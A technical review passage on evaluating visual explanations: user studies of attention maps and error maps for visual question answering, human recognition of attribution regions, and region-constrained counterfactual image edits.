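*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) studied how an attention map can mislead people about a model that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, earning a bonus for accurate predictions. One group also saw the model's attention map, averaged over the heads of its last layer.

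They were right 57.18% of the time without the map and 56.87% with it. The map did not help, though the difference is too small to count as harm. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In one example, the question is what kind of truck is in the picture. The attention map highlights the truck, so a viewer will expect a correct answer, but the model answers "pickup" when the vehicle is a dump truck. The map may accurately show that the model used the truck. The model's mistake was in how it interpreted the truck, which a heatmap cannot show.

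Ray and colleagues found that people generally expected a correct answer more often when the model's attention map more closely matched the deblurring maps that Das and colleagues had collected from people. But the match was about equally close whether the model was right or wrong, with an average rank correlation of 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so it gave people almost no information about whether an answer would be correct.

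Making the maps more human-like did not solve the problem. The researchers trained part of a second network to produce maps resembling the human ones, which raised the correlation to 0.57 for correct answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. These maps were much more plausible, but almost equally so when the model was wrong. A single attention head, chosen because its maps differed most between right and wrong answers, separated right from wrong better (0.35 and 0.31), although its maps were less like the human ones.

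They then added an error map. They trained the second network to also predict when the question-answering model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to mark the areas that led it to predict a failure. If both maps highlight the truck, the viewer knows that the model may misread it.

| Shown with the photograph and question | All questions | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
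| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected head's map and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

The paper describes the gain as 30%, but accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. With the selected head's map, part of the improvement came from people doubting more answers in general, including correct ones. With the human-like map, people judged both correct and incorrect answers more accurately. No group saw the error map alone, so it is unclear whether the attention maps helped.

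The second network could predict with about 70% accuracy whether the model would be right. Telling people its prediction might therefore have helped them more than drawing it as a map.

The researchers also tested an extreme version of this idea, a deliberately unfaithful map. It showed a blob in the middle of the image when the second network predicted a correct answer, and random noise when it predicted a wrong one. Their automatic score for helpfulness measures how well a map's match with human maps separates right answers from wrong ones. The unfaithful map scored 14.51, compared with 3.87 for the selected attention head. They did not test this map on people, but it works much like the highlighted punctuation that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

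### Recognising a scene from 5% of it

In a different kind of experiment, people view only the marked region of a photograph and report what they see. This shows how much information the region contains for a person. It cannot show that a map is useful, because the task is harder than looking at the whole photograph.

Müller and colleagues did this with the same 60 photographs and the same four kinds of region that they gave to their network. Each image showed only the top-ranked 5%, on black. In the first experiment, 24 people read a category name for one second and then saw a segment. They pressed one key if it matched the name and another if it did not, as quickly and accurately as they could. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. These are the average response times and error rates:

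| Region | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 881 ms, 3.1% | 980 ms, 4.9% | 1,006 ms, 10.0% |
| Drawing | 850 ms, 4.2% | 985 ms, 4.9% | 974 ms, 12.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 980 ms, 11.9% | 938 ms, 5.4% | 987 ms, 11.3% |
| XRAI | 962 ms, 9.2% | 1,210 ms, 12.5% | 1,141 ms, 17.9% |

For objects, people were faster and more accurate with regions from other people than with regions from either attribution method, Grad-CAM or XRAI. For indoor scenes and landscapes, Grad-CAM's regions were as good as the human ones, and only XRAI's were clearly worse.

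Some of these answers were too easy. Someone who reads "desert" and sees a dark square can reject the match without knowing that the square is a computer monitor. In the second experiment, 24 new participants therefore got mismatched names only from the same type of scene, such as "office" for a dining room:

| Region | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 900 ms, 4.0% | 1,026 ms, 6.2% | 1,014 ms, 12.9% |
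| Drawing | 828 ms, 4.2% | 995 ms, 9.0% | 947 ms, 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 1,059 ms, 15.0% | 976 ms, 6.0% | 1,002 ms, 15.0% |
| XRAI | 947 ms, 7.5% | 1,292 ms, 16.2% | 1,088 ms, 19.4% |

The two attribution methods now had opposite weaknesses. Grad-CAM's regions were the hardest to recognise for objects, because they often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill. XRAI's were the hardest for indoor scenes, because it tended to choose a single area with sharp edges, such as a chair seat, a table leg or a blank screen. Grad-CAM was more likely to show the dishes on a dining table, which make the room recognisable.

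In the third experiment, 32 people who had taken part in one of the first two rated how well each segment depicted its category, from 1 to 10. The ratings followed the same pattern. For objects, drawings scored 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM scored 7.2, gaze 7.0, drawings 6.8 and XRAI 4.5. For landscapes, XRAI was again last at 5.7, and the others scored between 7.0 and 7.2. Opinions were a good guide here, unlike in the alignment study. This is probably because judging how well a segment depicts a desert is almost the same task as recognising the desert.

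The network had scored zero on the indoor segments, but people could recognise most of them, so a region that helps people may be of little use to the model. No method was best for people on every type of image.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, had found the opposite when comparing regions chosen by people and by models. In their segment-ranking experiment, people needed fewer segments to name a scene when a model had ranked the segments than when humans had, apparently because the human rankings neglected the surroundings.

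The two results are compatible if they differ because of the annotation protocol. The gaze and drawn regions in the later study included plenty of context. In the earlier study, people ranked ready-made pieces, and the most important pieces do not necessarily make the most informative sequence. If the first five pieces all show parts of the same bed, the fourth and fifth add little, although each is important on its own. Showing a lamp or a window instead would give the viewer more information. Neither study supports a general rule that people, or models, choose the better regions for human viewers.

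*MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses a similar task to compare four explanation methods. Participants choose the object's name from four options or answer "not sure". Every method reveals the same amount of the image, so none can score higher just by revealing more.

### Drawing a region to ask a question

In all these studies, people receive a region and have to interpret it. People can also draw a region themselves and use it to query the model.

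A visual counterfactual explanation is an edited copy of an image that gets a different label from the classifier. If a classifier labels a bird a jay, the edited copy might show what would change the label to "bulbul". *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an earlier method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Viewers couldn't tell from the result which of these changes affected the label.

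Their solution is to allow changes only inside a chosen region. If x* is the original image, R is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and y is the new label, the edited image x must satisfy two conditions:

- The classifier's top label for x is y.
- (1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x*, so every pixel outside the region stays the same.

Editing only the head and then only the body gives two separate answers about the jay.

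The edits come from a generative model trained to fill holes in photographs. It starts from a noisy version of the region and removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the filling towards the new label. Classifiers give poor gradients for noisy images, so the method first estimates the finished picture and computes the gradient from that. It also smooths and rescales the gradients to prevent visible artefacts. Starting from a partly noisy region instead of pure noise preserves more of the original content.

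The region can come from an attribution method, an object detector or a person. To produce a region automatically, the researchers compute integrated gradients, sum their absolute values within small square cells and keep the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image. Without the cells, the region would be made up of scattered single pixels.

They tested the method on three pairs of similar animals, editing images of each animal to get the label of the other. The table shows how often the edit changed the classifier's label:

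| Region that could change | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution, 10% of image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% of image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% of image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The edited images were also more realistic than those from earlier methods. For zebras and horses, the method scored 8.0 on FID, which compares the overall statistics of edited and original images (lower is better). The best earlier method scored 33.1. Some of that gain comes from leaving 90% of each picture unchanged.

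The random shapes stood in for regions drawn by users, and edits within them often changed the label. If changing almost any tenth or fifth of a photograph can do this, a successful edit shows only that some new content there can outweigh the rest of the image, not that the classifier originally relied on that region. Edits within regions chosen by attribution succeeded slightly more often than edits within the random ones, even though the chosen regions covered no more of the image.

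The edited region is therefore more informative than the label change. Suppose an engineer outlines the lesion on the X-ray in the hospital marker example and asks a generative model to edit that region so that the first classifier reports no disease. Removing the lesion would barely change the score, so the model might instead paint another hospital's marker in the middle of the lung. The label would change, but the engineer would need to see the picture to learn about the shortcut.

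An attribution method finds regions where the classifier is sensitive, and these can include ones that nobody had thought of. But the classifier's gradients then determine both the region and the edit, so success is partly built in, and a poor attribution method may miss the evidence that matters. A user instead draws a region to test a hypothesis, such as that the beak alone would be enough. The drawn region does not have to be faithful to the model, because it defines the test and is not itself a result.

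Sobieski and colleagues built a simple brush tool for this. In their examples, a classifier changed its label from cat to tiger when the method altered only the paws, and also when it altered only the snout. Both times, the new fur had a tiger's colouring. In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning only one into a zucchini changed the label. These examples are hand-picked, and the tests scored the edited images, not what people learned from them. The tool's usefulness could be measured like a heatmap's, by checking whether people who had used it predicted the classifier's output on new images more accurately.

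In several later methods, an algorithm chooses the region. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) thresholds a class activation map and keeps everything outside the resulting region fixed. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to adapt the editable area while it generates the image, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) computes a new mask at every step.

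In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) replace parts of one image's internal features with parts from an image of another class. To decide which parts to replace, they multiply an attribution map by an outline of the object, which sets everything in the background to zero. This keeps the edits on the object and makes them easier to understand. It also rules out evidence outside the object, so a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water would appear to rely on the bird. A user who suspected that the classifier relied on the water could brush over it and see what changed.
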